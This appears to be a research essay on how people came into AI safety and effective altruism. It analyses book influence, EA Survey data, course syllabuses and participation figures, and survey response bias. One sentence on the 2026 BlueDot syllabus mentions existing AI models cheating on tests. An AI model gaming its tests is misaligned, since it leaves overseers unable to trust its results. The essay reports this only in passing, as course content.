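| *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom | 2014 | A machine much smarter than people could become impossible to stop, so its makers must learn to control it before they build it |
| *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell | 2019 | AI systems should be unsure what people want and learn it by watching them, instead of pursuing a fixed goal |
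| *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord | 2020 | Humanity faces about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century, and AI is the largest single risk |
| *The Alignment Problem*, by Brian Christian | 2020 | Machine learning systems already fail to do what their designers intend, and fixing this is a research problem |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | A superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, so the world should stop the race to build one |

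Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Christian is a science writer, and Soares is the president of MIRI. Ord's book covers pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers as well as AI, so a reader could easily go into a different field.

*Superintelligence* was the only one of the five books on sale before October 2019. Most of the influences described in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had taken effect by 2018, so Bostrom ranked high there without competition from the other four books. In the 2023 survey, respondents credited his writing and Ord's equally often, while Russell and Christian were not among the writers they named most. Those answers cover everything an author wrote, not just these books.

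### What the EA Survey counts as a book

| EA Survey | First heard of effective altruism through a book, article or blog post |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.5% (book 6%, article or blog post 4.5%) |
| 2020 | 9% |
| 2022 | 13.1% |
| 2024 | 12.7% |

In 2019 books had their own category, but Rethink Priorities merged it with articles and blog posts the following year, so the later percentages don't measure books alone. Among respondents in 2024 who said what kind of thing they had read, 111 named a book, 65 an article and 24 a blog. Three of the 65 had learned of the movement from news about FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. Scott Alexander's blog has its own category, so most people who came through it aren't in these figures, though a few named it here anyway. In *EA Survey 2022*, that category had more than a third as many people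 as the combined category for books, articles and blog posts.

The apparent rise between 2019 and 2022 may be mostly due to a change in how answers were sorted. Moss found 33 people who had ticked "Other" in 2019 but described a book, article or blog, and left them under "Other" in the main results. Moving them would raise that year's share to about 12%. In 2022 the survey team did move such answers, reassigning 116 of the 283 people who had chosen "Other". So reading probably brought in a fairly steady share of effective altruists over these years. The share was only 9.2% among the newest cohort in 2024, which doesn't suggest that books were becoming the main introduction.

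### Books about giving, and a novel

Since 2019 the EA Survey has also asked people to describe in their own words how they first heard of effective altruism, and the survey team has sorted the answers by author and title. Of the 139 people who commented on a book in 2019, half mentioned Peter Singer and 35% mentioned William MacAskill. The most mentioned books were MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (35%) and Singer's *The Life You Can Save* (22%) and *The Most Good You Can Do* (19%). All three are about how to help others as much as possible, and none is mainly about AI.

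Books by Singer and MacAskill were again the most common answers in 2022, followed by HPMOR. Of the 111 people who named a book in 2024, 33 chose *Doing Good Better*, 23 chose *The Life You Can Save*, 10 chose *The Most Good You Can Do*, another 10 mentioned a book by Singer without giving its title, and five chose HPMOR. These were the most common answers, so no more than five people can have named any one book about AI.

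The book on this list most closely connected to AI safety is Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Its count is too low because many people who came through the novel answered "LessWrong" instead. In 2019, 24% of the 58 people who explained that answer mentioned the novel.

*Superintelligence* may have brought more people into AI safety than the EA Survey suggests, because the survey asks how people found effective altruism, and Bostrom's book isn't an introduction to that. Someone who read the book in 2015, started to worry about AI and heard of effective altruism from a colleague a year later should answer "personal contact". *Doing Good Better* may also have started a number of careers in AI safety, since many effective altruists came for global poverty and changed their minds later. The survey can't confirm either guess, because it doesn't connect what people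 read with the jobs they took.

More people credit books when they can name everything that was important in getting them involved. In 2024, 36.1% of highly engaged respondents and 18.3% of the others ticked a book, which probably works out to about 28% overall. That is more than twice the share who first heard of effective altruism through the merged category, which covers reading of any kind. Apparently, many people hear of the movement somewhere else and then become more involved after reading a book.

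Whether someone has read a book is a poor guide to whether it influenced them. In the comments on the 2022 results, one of the survey's authors noted that many more effective altruists had read a book about the movement than had been to a local group, even among the highly engaged. Yet respondents credited local groups considerably more often than books.

### Three replies about *Superintelligence*

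One confident claim about *Superintelligence* rests on little evidence. In the early 2020s, a Finnish data scientist was one of hundreds of people taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Reading Bostrom's book had made her take AI risk less seriously, partly because of a passage about imitating the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. She wondered what had persuaded people who, like her, had worked with machine learning before coming to AI safety, so she looked for them in the course's online chat and wrote to them.

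Three people who fitted her description answered. They had first heard of AI safety in different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. This surprised her, and she wondered whether it might be a good first book to recommend after all.

Then someone else she had written to commented that they had read *Superintelligence* and thought well of it, but hadn't mentioned it. She explained that she had left this person out because they seemed to have become interested in AI safety before they had any experience of machine learning, but they had actually done a little academic work on AI beforehand. She wrote that she might have counted them if she had known, which would have made the result three out of four, or four out of four if the book had influenced them after all. A fifth person never replied.

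Her original statement was accurate, because the commenter wasn't one of the three. But the result depended on a judgement about one person's background. Three answers would prove little in any case. If the book had deeply influenced only half of all such people, three chosen at random would still all name it one time in eight.

Her other enquiries were just as informal but gave different results. When she asked friends in her local effective altruism group what they had read before AI risk convinced them, they most often said that they had always found the subject important and had started reading for that reason. A friend who did research on algorithms borrowed *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* from the library. He found Bostrom's book slightly mad and Russell's far more sensible, but still decided to stay out of AI safety.

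Three of Nonlinear's interviewees also credited *Superintelligence* with bringing them in, so the claim has support beyond this episode. But like Open Philanthropy's respondents, they had succeeded in entering the field, so their answers can show that the book helped some people, but not what share of its readers it helped.

### The 2025 book: readers or applicants?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. According to *Book Review*, published on Alexander's blog, it explains why AI is dangerous, tells a fictional story of how a disaster might happen, and then discusses what to do. A passage quoted by MIRI (2025) expresses the hope of rallying "key decision-makers and regular people", so recruiting researchers was not the main aim. By then MIRI had shifted from technical research towards warning the public.

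The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, so a lot of people bought it, but some of them already agreed with it. MIRI (2026) thanked "the community" and wrote that the book might never have made the list without its help. At the end of 2025, MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's effects with confidence. The promising signs it listed were press coverage, better conversations with policymakers and greater awareness among the people its staff met, none of which measures how many people wanted to work on the problem.

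The most careful measurement comes from an event at Harvard where Soares gave a short talk on the book, discussed it with Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unchecked. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

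Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger because people chose from ranges, some of them 20 points wide, and the median moved from one range to the next. There was no comparison group, and people who had just spent an hour with the book's co-author may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

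Forty-two of them said they had already heard or read a great deal about the danger or were experts on it, and one had heard nothing. The 15 who had heard a little were the most likely to raise their estimates; nine did, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs.

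The survey had no questions about whether people had read the book or were thinking of changing career. The audience also wasn't an obvious source of recruits, since it included 13 retired people and 13 students.

Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* reports that AI Safety Quest, which offers advice calls to people interested in the field, had received "several applications" that gave the book as a reason for their interest. Without the total number of applications, we can't tell how large a share this was, and people who book a call may never work in the field. Lens Academy also has a reason to think well of the book, because it built an introductory course around it. It believes the book works better on newcomers than on people already in the field, which matches the Harvard results, though one person in the field replied that they liked it.

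Some of the book's effect will be hard to see in surveys. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video about the book and directs viewers to training and jobs, so a viewer who later enters the field might credit 80,000 Hours instead of the book. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 e-books and suggested sending one to a friend. Someone who became interested that way could name either the friend or the book. Books and personal contacts already overlapped in 2019, when about 5% of the people who explained how a personal contact had introduced them to effective altruism mentioned a book, which the contact had sometimes given them.

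It may also be too soon for the book to show up in surveys. If new people take two to four years to come to advisers' attention, as Rose estimated, someone who first heard of AI risk from the book in September 2025 would appear in a survey like Open Philanthropy's between late 2027 and late 2029.

### Instead of the essays, or as well?

The surveys can't show directly whether books displaced the Sequences. If books had, we would expect newer entrants to have read a book but not the essays, and the surveys don't record both kinds of reading for the same people over time.

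The surveys give little support to the idea that books displaced the essays. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, more people credited Yudkowsky's writing than Bostrom's and Ord's combined. Among people who took the LessWrong census, the share who had read at least half of the essays was slightly higher in 2023, when four of the five books were available, than in 2013, before any of them came out. But the census could understate displacement, because it would miss anyone who read *Superintelligence* instead of the essays and never visited LessWrong.

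In individual histories, people more often seem to have read a book as well as other material, though usually HPMOR rather than the essays, as with Alex Turner and Ryan Kidd. At least one of the data scientist's three respondents had apparently come across AI safety on LessWrong before reading Bostrom, who made the case more persuasively. Marius Hobbhahn is the clearest example of someone who may have started with a book alone.

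Readers who skipped the essays could still pick up some of Yudkowsky's ideas from Bostrom. *Superintelligence* discusses at length Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

The overlap is much greater with the 2025 book, because Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences and co-wrote the book. If newcomers start reading it instead of the Sequences, they will still be learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky, though in a different format and with a second author. A survey that asks about "Yudkowsky's works", as Open Philanthropy's did in 2020, would put both groups in the same category and would not show the change.

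## Did structured courses become the main way in?

Courses have become a common step towards a career in AI safety, but most people who take them seem to have heard of the subject somewhere else first. The courses also changed what newcomers read. The best-known one did not require any of the Sequences in 2022, and its 2026 successor doesn't either. The evidence on how people first heard of AI safety is weakest for the past two years, because about half of all participants took their course after the latest surveys of effective altruists and people working on AI risk.

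### From a reading group to a course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group that met to discuss papers and blog posts. Newcomers often lacked the background to follow and stopped coming, while experienced members learned little. That November, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the problem with a local organiser and offered to put together a reading list that would take people through the subject in order.

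An earlier project called RAISE tried to build an AI safety course by writing its own teaching material, and failed. Ngo's course used existing texts. The person behind RAISE later concluded that this was the main difference between the two, and was surprised that it wasn't money or senior staff.

Cambridge's effective altruism group tested the list in early 2021 on ten leaders of local AI safety groups. That summer it opened the course to anyone, under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work.) The main organiser expected about 50 applications and got about 260. The group accepted 168 people and put them in discussion groups of about five with similar backgrounds, each with a facilitator. Each week for seven weeks, they read for about two hours and then discussed the texts online for an hour and a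 half. Afterwards they could spend four weeks on a project of their own.

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, grew out of these groups and took over the course. The format has changed little. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants now read and write for two to three hours before each two-hour meeting, which they attend in groups of about eight, and they can take the course over six weeks or in six days.

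ARENA runs five-week courses in machine learning engineering in London. Participants mostly write code, and in one early exercise they build from scratch a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. MATS, the research training programme, gives its scholars a mentor and a research project. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS added weekly discussions of AI safety strategy, because scholars the previous summer had been much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would help.

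These programmes partly recruit from one another. The reading list for the MATS discussions assumes that the average scholar has already completed the alignment version of the Cambridge course. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, asked its 2026 applicants to have taken "a first step into AI Safety" and gave a BlueDot course as an example. So someone who enters the field through MATS may well have already taken two or three courses, and may have heard of AI safety long before the first.

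### How many people took part

| Programme | When | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Early 2021 | 10 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Summer 2021 | 168 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2022 | 400 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2023 | 900 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2024 | 3,500 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 and 2026 | more than 5,000 |
| ARENA 4.0 | – | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | – | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 |
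| ARENA 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 |

The BlueDot figures come from BlueDot Impact's *About us*, which gives a total of over 10,000 by 2026 but no separate number for 2025. The figures for the three earlier years add up to 4,800, close to the total of about 5,000 that BlueDot Impact gave in 2025, so they are probably not cumulative. If so, 2025 and 2026 together account for a little over 5,000 people. The totals include students on AI governance and biosecurity courses, and some of the biosecurity students presumably had no plans to work on AI.

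Even so, the growth is striking. More people took a BlueDot course in 2024 than have ever answered a LessWrong census.

Most of the people BlueDot Impact has trained can't have gone on to work in AI safety, because the field is too small. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that "something like two to three thousand people" were working full time on making AI go well. Even if all of them had taken a BlueDot course, at least 70% of BlueDot's trainees would be doing something else.

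BlueDot Impact's claim on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months is therefore hard to take at face value. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, about the size of the entire field. The page for the technical course has a more believable figure, that "100s" of alumni now work on making AI go well. The 25% may cover only people who finished a recent course, or include jobs in biosecurity and government that Erwan left out of his estimate. At AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, 5% to 10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers.

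BlueDot also calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". If "100s" means 200 to 999, its alumni are 7% to 50% of the people Erwan counted. The claim could be true in the sense that no other programme has taught more of the field, but alumni didn't necessarily enter the field through the course. For example, the page quotes Neel Nanda as an alumnus who recommends the course, and he had found LessWrong years before the course existed.

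### What the courses ask people to read

A syllabus is better evidence of reading than most survey answers because it lists the texts. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* lists the core and further readings for the version used in late 2022. BlueDot's 2026 course on technical AI safety covers similar topics in units such as *The technical challenge with AI*, *Training safer models*, *Detecting danger*, *Understanding AI* and *Minimising harm*.

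| Type of required reading | Late 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Sequences | 0 | 0 |
| Other posts on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum | 6 | 3 |
| Machine learning papers and research reports | 8 | 5 |
| Documents from AI companies | 8 | 8 |
| Everything else | 13 | 22 |
| Items counted | 35 | 38 |

The count leaves out career advice and the optional introduction to machine learning that opened the 2022 course. It includes all three texts from which the 2022 participants chose one. For 2026, it covers 38 items from the five units on AI safety itself, including the documents on Anthropic, one of four companies that participants can choose to study. Many of the texts appeared in more than one place, so someone else might put a few of them in different rows, but the zeros wouldn't change.

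The 2022 and current reading lists have no required text in common. "What Failure Looks Like", a 2019 Alignment Forum post by the researcher Paul Christiano on how AI could go wrong gradually, was required in 2022 and is now optional. An essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard was optional in 2022 and is now required.

The 2022 and 2026 lists each include eight documents from AI companies. In 2022 these were mostly blog posts about experiments, such as OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback. The 2026 list includes Anthropic's safety policy and two system cards, the reports that companies publish on how they tested a new model. The "everything else" category grew the most, and now includes several animated videos and several short explainers written for the course.

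The courses include a little of Yudkowsky's work, mostly as optional reading. Under further readings, Ngo listed a podcast conversation between Yudkowsky and Sam Harris and called it "probably the best standalone resource for introducing AGI risk". The same week's list includes "The Power of Intelligence", a short 2007 essay that also appears in the ebook of the Sequences. Another group's adaptation of the course, the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, makes that essay optional too. One of BlueDot's advanced units, *Further Understanding the Alignment Problem*, requires Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, and pairs it with Christiano's reply. Students who reach that unit read Yudkowsky as one side of a technical argument, and they don't need to have read the essays on rationality first.

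Probably only a minority of participants read the optional texts. Participants in summer 2021 spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course. Excluding the discussion, they had a little over three hours, enough for the core readings and perhaps one or two optional ones. One participant spent 85 hours in total and read 90% of the optional texts, but that was clearly unusual.

Some of the ideas reach students by other routes. The 2022 course assigned a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. The first unit of the 2026 course includes a video on how AI "can turn your wishes against you", which is also the theme of Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". But the 2026 course relies much more on what existing models have done, such as cheating on tests, and less on thought experiments.

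Most BlueDot students now start with a different course, AGI Strategy, which is open to people of any background. It covers AI-assisted pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and the concentration of power. The required reading for one section of its unit *Defence in Depth* includes an open letter calling for an international treaty on AI and a chapter from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on the race to build AGI. A student could finish the course understanding the policy debate fairly well without learning what the Sequences are.

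### What participants reported

The summer 2021 course has the most detailed published feedback. Of the 168 participants, about 120 attended at least three quarters of the discussions and 83 filled in the final questionnaire. On average, those 83 put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it.

The organisers asked for both figures at the end because applicants might exaggerate their interest to get a place. That is sensible, but it means the "before" figure depends on memory. People who had lost interest were also less likely to fill in the form. If the other 85 participants didn't change their minds, the average rise across the whole course was about five points instead of ten.

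The starting figure matters more here than the rise, because people who already thought they were more likely than not to work on AI safety had presumably heard of it some time before. Their answers about risk are consistent with this. After seven weeks of reading about how AI could cause a catastrophe, 42% were more concerned than before, 49% felt the same and 5% were less concerned. The readings were also only partly new to them, and they rated their novelty 6.9 out of 10 on average.

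Several comments describe a long-standing interest that the course turned into something more definite. One person had been considering AI safety for five years and decided against it. Another finally read things they had "been planning to read for several years". A third had intended to leave their job to spend more time on AI safety, and found this easier to plan once they had a regular time to think about it. But at least one person said they would "probably not have taken AI safety seriously at all" without the course, though they may have heard of it before and dismissed it.

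The 15 facilitators who answered thought that an average of 1.5 people in each group, or roughly three in ten participants, were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety.

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the 2023 compilation that also covers AI Safety Support's survey, includes a later set of answers from 61 AGI Safety Fundamentals respondents. Most said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course. Many planned to read more, or to apply for, start or finish a PhD or another degree. Only two said they would seek funding, which surprised the compiler.

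These are plans, so they don't show how many people found a job. The compilation also has no results on where the 61 had first heard of AI safety or what they had read. Such results would have been hard to interpret, because the survey was announced on LessWrong, and people who saw the announcement there already knew the site.

ARENA judges each round by whether it attracted strong participants, taught them the skills, connected them with the AI safety community and sped up their move into the field. The last criterion shows that the course is for people with some interest in entering the field, since it can't speed up a career change for anyone else. Participants in the seventh round rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, up from 8.9 in the sixth, but enjoyment is a poor measure of whether a course changed anyone's career.

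*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time programme that teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays. Participants estimated how likely they would have been to finish the material alone. The average was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 respondents said 30% or less. The material is freely available, so TARA mainly added a timetable and other people to study with. People often overestimate what they would finish alone, so the true figure may be lower.

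All of these numbers come from organisations assessing their own work, often for readers who include their funders. That is a good reason to doubt their claims about how many careers they launched. Their reports of what participants had done beforehand are less suspect, because a programme has little to gain from showing that its students were already interested.

### First contact or second step?

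If courses had replaced the essays as the place where people first hear of AI safety, many recent entrants would name a course when asked where they first came across the subject, and few would name LessWrong, a friend or 80,000 Hours. If a course is usually a second step, few people would name one as their first contact, but more would mention one when asked what had influenced them. Most course participants would also say they first heard of AI safety from an earlier source.

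None of these programmes appears to have published participants' answers to a first-contact question, so nobody can test this directly. The closest evidence is from the EA Survey, where few people report first hearing of effective altruism through an introductory course. This is consistent with courses being a second step, but it concerns courses about effective altruism rather than AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2023 results on influence are less helpful, because the course was still too new for many respondents to name it.

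How the organisers found their first participants is better evidence. They advertised the 2021 course on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, where nearly everyone would have heard of AI risk. They also designed it for people who already knew about the subject. They thought newcomers were already finding it through *Superintelligence*, LessWrong, friends, effective altruism or Rob Miles's videos, but had no orderly way to get from a popular introduction to current research. Many spent months or years reading blog posts on their own.

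Individual histories fit this account. Ryan Kidd and at least two of the participants whom the Finnish data scientist asked about *Superintelligence* had come across AI safety before they took the course. One person in the first trial group had apparently got the idea from popular introductions, including Yudkowsky's, that any advanced AI must pursue a goal, and learned only from Ngo's course readings that this wasn't a logical necessity.

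So the evidence favours courses as a second step, at least up to about 2024. Courses may still have displaced the essays among people who were already curious, even if they introduced hardly anyone to the subject. Someone who heard about AI risk from a friend in 2012 and wanted to know more would probably have ended up in the LessWrong archive and started with the Sequences. In 2022, someone in the same position could apply for a course whose reading list didn't include them. The syllabuses show that this was possible, but finding out how often it happened would require asking course participants whether they had also read the Sequences.

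Since 2024, more people may have first heard of AI risk through a course. BlueDot Impact now advertises, and it offers a free two-hour online course, The Future of AI, that requires no previous knowledge. Someone who clicks on an advertisement without ever having thought about AI risk could truthfully say that they first heard of it from BlueDot. BlueDot can link website visits to applications, so it may know how many applicants its advertisements bring in, but it would have to ask them what they had already heard about AI risk. Student groups have also made it easier to start. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets no work outside its weekly meetings, so a student could turn up out of mild curiosity.

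## How far does the choice of respondents distort the picture?

Some groups were more likely to respond than others, which makes many of the exact percentages unreliable. But this probably can't fully explain the largest change, the decline in people first hearing of effective altruism through LessWrong. In 2014, 35% of the effective altruists in the first EA Survey had reached the questionnaire through a link on LessWrong, compared with fewer than 1% in 2018. That difference alone could explain much of the apparent decline between those two surveys.

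### How unequal response changes a percentage

Suppose 1,000 people join a movement, 150 of them (15%) through a website. The website promotes a survey, so 30% of those 150 answer it, compared with 10% of the other 850. That gives 45 respondents who came through the website and 85 who didn't, so the website's share among respondents is 35%, more than twice the true share. This error occurs even if every answer is accurate, and a larger survey with the same two response rates would be just as wrong.

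If a share p of people came by some route, and they are r times as likely to answer as everyone else, their share among respondents is

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

In the example, p is 0.15 and r is 3, which gives 0.45 / 1.30, or about 35%. Only the ratio of the response rates matters, so rates of 90% and 30% would produce the same error.

Reversing the formula gives the true share as s / (s + r(1 − s)), where s is the share a survey finds. In 2014, 34.2% of respondents who remembered their first contact with effective altruism named LessWrong. The true share was also 34.2% if r was 1, but about 15% if r was 3.

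In their write-up of the 2017 EA Survey's methods, McGeoch and Hurford imagined a more extreme case, in which 400 of 500 men on one website answer but only 100 of 1,000 women in a Facebook group do. The population is 33% male but the sample is 80% male, so r is 8.

Nobody has measured r for any real route, because that would require knowing how many people took that route. Pollsters can compare their samples with an election result, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that effective altruism has no such benchmark. *Methodology* does list response rates for a few groups. In 2018, 19% of Giving What We Can's members took the survey. The rate was about 40% for EA Forum users, 43% for members of local groups, and between 31% and 50% for particular local groups. The highest rate is 2.6 times the lowest.

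For a statistical model it was considering, Rethink Priorities assumed that response rates would mostly lie between 15% and 80%, depending on where people found the link. It called this range "totally ad-hoc". The top of the range is 5.3 times the bottom, so an r of 5 is about the highest these assumptions allow. Actual response rates give some support for an r of 2 or 3.

These rates are for the groups people belonged to when they took the survey, which may have little to do with how they first heard of effective altruism. People who came by one route end up spread across many groups, so r should be closer to 1 for most routes.

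The survey team estimated that it reached about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists in 2019, and considered rates of 10% to 30% for moderately engaged ones. The survey will therefore tend to undercount any route whose recruits stay on the edge of the movement, as many readers of Scott Alexander's blog seem to.

### Where the survey links appeared

The volunteers behind the first EA Survey posted it on LessWrong but not on the websites of 80,000 Hours, GiveWell or Giving What We Can. Hurford and colleagues blamed this partly on their own poor planning. One organiser guessed in a later discussion that the survey had captured a quarter to a half of all effective altruists, but a larger share of those on LessWrong and Facebook. As people suggested in the same discussion, it is safer to read the result as a count than as a share of the movement. At least 255 effective altruists had come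 through LessWrong.

To check its sample, the team messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's main Facebook group, offering a chance to win $250, and 28 took the survey. They resembled the people who had clicked the link in the group, but with so few respondents, even a gap of 19 percentage points in the share of students could have been due to chance.

In another check, the groups matched less well. Hurford and colleagues compared EA Survey respondents who had arrived from LessWrong with the effective altruists in the 2013 LessWrong census, who should have been much the same group. Students made up 33% of the EA Survey group and 46% of the census group. Among non-students, the median annual donation was $1,000 in the EA Survey group and $50 in the census group. So even when a survey reaches the right website, the people who answer may not be typical of its users.

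| EA Survey | Arrived through LessWrong | First heard of effective altruism there | Arrived through 80,000 Hours | First heard of effective altruism there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 35.4% | 34.2% | – | 5.5% |
| 2017 | 2.2% | 2nd | – | 5th |
| 2018 | 0.6% | 12% | 6.3% | 8% |
| 2020 | 4.4% | about 8% | 22.6% | 12.8% |
| 2022 | 0.8% | – | 20.8% | 13.5% |
| 2024 | – | 6–7% | 18.5% | 15.8% |

"Arrived through" a source means reaching the questionnaire from a link there. The 2020 figure for LessWrong includes arrivals from the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit.

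Survey links on LessWrong can't explain the site's high share in later surveys. Whetstone and Hurford (2018) record in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that only 22 of 3,537 people reached the survey through LessWrong and another 20 through its San Francisco Bay Area group. About 310 respondents had first heard of effective altruism from the site. Even if all 42 were among them, leaving them out would lower LessWrong's share only from 12% to 10.5%. A further 244 people came through Slate Star Codex or a mailing list for alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality's programmes, and some of those had surely started on LessWrong too. But most people from LessWrong must have found the survey in places with no particular connection to the site.

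The figures for 80,000 Hours are harder to trust. In 2017 it mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. One of its staff thought that heavier promotion could have more than doubled the number of responses and brought in more people who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours. By 2020 its link to the survey was the largest source of respondents, with 465 people. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of respondents who had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours rose from 8% to 12.8%, while the share who reached the survey through its link more than tripled.

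### Removing a source's own referrals

One remedy is to leave out everyone who reached the survey through the organisation being measured. When Rethink Priorities did this for 80,000 Hours in 2020, its share of first contacts fell from 12.8% to about 8%, and the share of respondents who said it had been important in getting them involved fell from just over 50% to about 45%. In 2024, the same exclusion lowered the share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5% and the share who said it had been important from 59.2% to 53.2%.

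Rethink Priorities called removing these respondents "an extreme over-correction", because people who discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours are more likely to read its newsletter. Suppose a survey reaches 400 people, and 60 of them (15%) discovered the movement through a website, which matches the true share. If 40 of those 60 clicked the survey link on that website, along with 40 others, removing all 80 leaves 20 out of 320, or 6%, which is less than half the true share.

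The published percentages also indicate roughly how people who reached the survey through the 80,000 Hours link first heard of effective altruism. The fall in the 2020 share when they are removed implies that nearly three in ten first heard of it from 80,000 Hours. In 2024 the figure was about a third, so in both years most of those removed had first heard of it some other way.

Analysts could compromise by counting each person who used the link as half a respondent. The share for 80,000 Hours would then be about 11% in 2020 and 14% in 2024. The choice of method changes the level a good deal but hardly affects the trend, since the share rises by three or four percentage points between those years whether these respondents are counted fully, as half or not at all.

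Some other results barely depend on where people found the survey link. In Rethink Priorities' comparison for 2020, the share who rated a longtermist cause at least as highly as any other was between 45% and 57% for every major source of respondents except Giving What We Can, where it was 25% of only 37 people. Reweighting the larger groups couldn't change the overall share much, because an average must fall within the range of the groups it combines. Results on first contact depend more on the source of respondents, since an organisation that promotes the survey may also be where they had their first contact.

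Rethink Priorities also compared people who answered early with those who answered late, on the assumption that late respondents are more like people who never answer. The earliest quarter were more engaged than the latest quarter and more likely to give animal welfare their top rating (22% compared with 15%), but the share who gave a longtermist cause their top rating hardly varied. The published comparison doesn't include where people first heard of effective altruism.

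### People who left

Leaving AI safety has the same effect on the results as not answering the survey. If 80% of the people who joined through friends are still involved after five years, but only 40% of those who joined through podcasts are, r is 2 for friends compared with podcasts, even if everyone who remains takes the survey.

Estimates of how many effective altruists stay for about five years vary widely. Comparing the sizes of successive surveys suggested about 60%, and Giving What We Can's records suggested 74%. Matching email addresses gave only 16%, but many people had probably changed their address or left it out.

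Recent surveys may understate how many people podcasts brought in between about 2014 and 2017. In a discussion of the 2020 results, the survey team compared respondents from the 2019 and 2020 surveys who said they had joined in those years. The share who came through podcasts was lower in 2020 than in 2019, while the share who came through personal contact changed less. Unless this was noise, people who came through podcasts had left or stopped answering faster than others.

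Rethink Priorities has tried to reach people who left effective altruism, or who came across it and never joined. It planned to recruit up to 200 people and let each direct $100 to charity. Since these people don't read the movement's websites, it asked Forum users to pass the link to individuals they knew. It expected the sample to be unrepresentative, and anyone who had lost touch with the whole community would still be hard to find. But their answers could show things the EA Survey can't, such as whether LessWrong drew in many people who soon lost interest.

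### Unreliable memories

Respondents' accounts of how they had found the survey often differed from the link data. In 2014, only 45% of those who had clicked the LessWrong link said they had found the survey through LessWrong, and the figure for the Facebook group was 22%. In 2017, 73% of those who arrived from the movement's newsletter named it as their source.

Most of these people probably remembered what they had done a few minutes earlier. A friend might have recommended the survey, or they might have seen it in one place and clicked on it in another. McGeoch and Hurford suggested the latter, and considered the link data more reliable. But if people's accounts of how they reached a web page differ from the records, their accounts of what first interested them in a movement ten years ago deserve some caution. Later events can also change what people remember. Someone who goes on to work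 with LessWrong users may remember LessWrong as the beginning and forget the link on another blog that led there.

### Changing categories

Noticeably fewer people in 2024 than in 2022 said that "the online EA community" had been important in getting them involved. But the 2024 questionnaire listed the EA Forum separately for the first time, which gave people who would once have ticked the general option a more specific one. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that online discussion had become less important.

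Some routes into effective altruism had no category of their own, so they don't appear in the survey's main table. In 2020, 17 of the 167 people who chose "Other" had discovered effective altruism on YouTube, and nine of those named two French channels, Mr. Phi and Science4All. The survey reaches relatively few people outside the English-speaking parts of the movement, so such channels may have mattered more than nine answers suggest.

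### Recent arrivals

About 7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism from a podcast, compared with about 2% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey that year. Open Philanthropy mostly reached people who had been involved for several years, and the surge in podcast recruits came in 2020. Among EA Survey respondents who had joined before 2017, the podcast figure was 3%, so most of the gap between the two surveys seems to be due to when their respondents joined.

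### AI researchers outside these communities

A machine learning researcher who hears about AI safety from a colleague or at a conference may never see a link to any of these surveys. No value of r can correct for this, because people who had no chance of answering aren't in the data. Surveys of AI researchers in general do give some idea of what such people know.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, while about 100 were doctoral students and 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Field also invited AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, where the survey began as a project.

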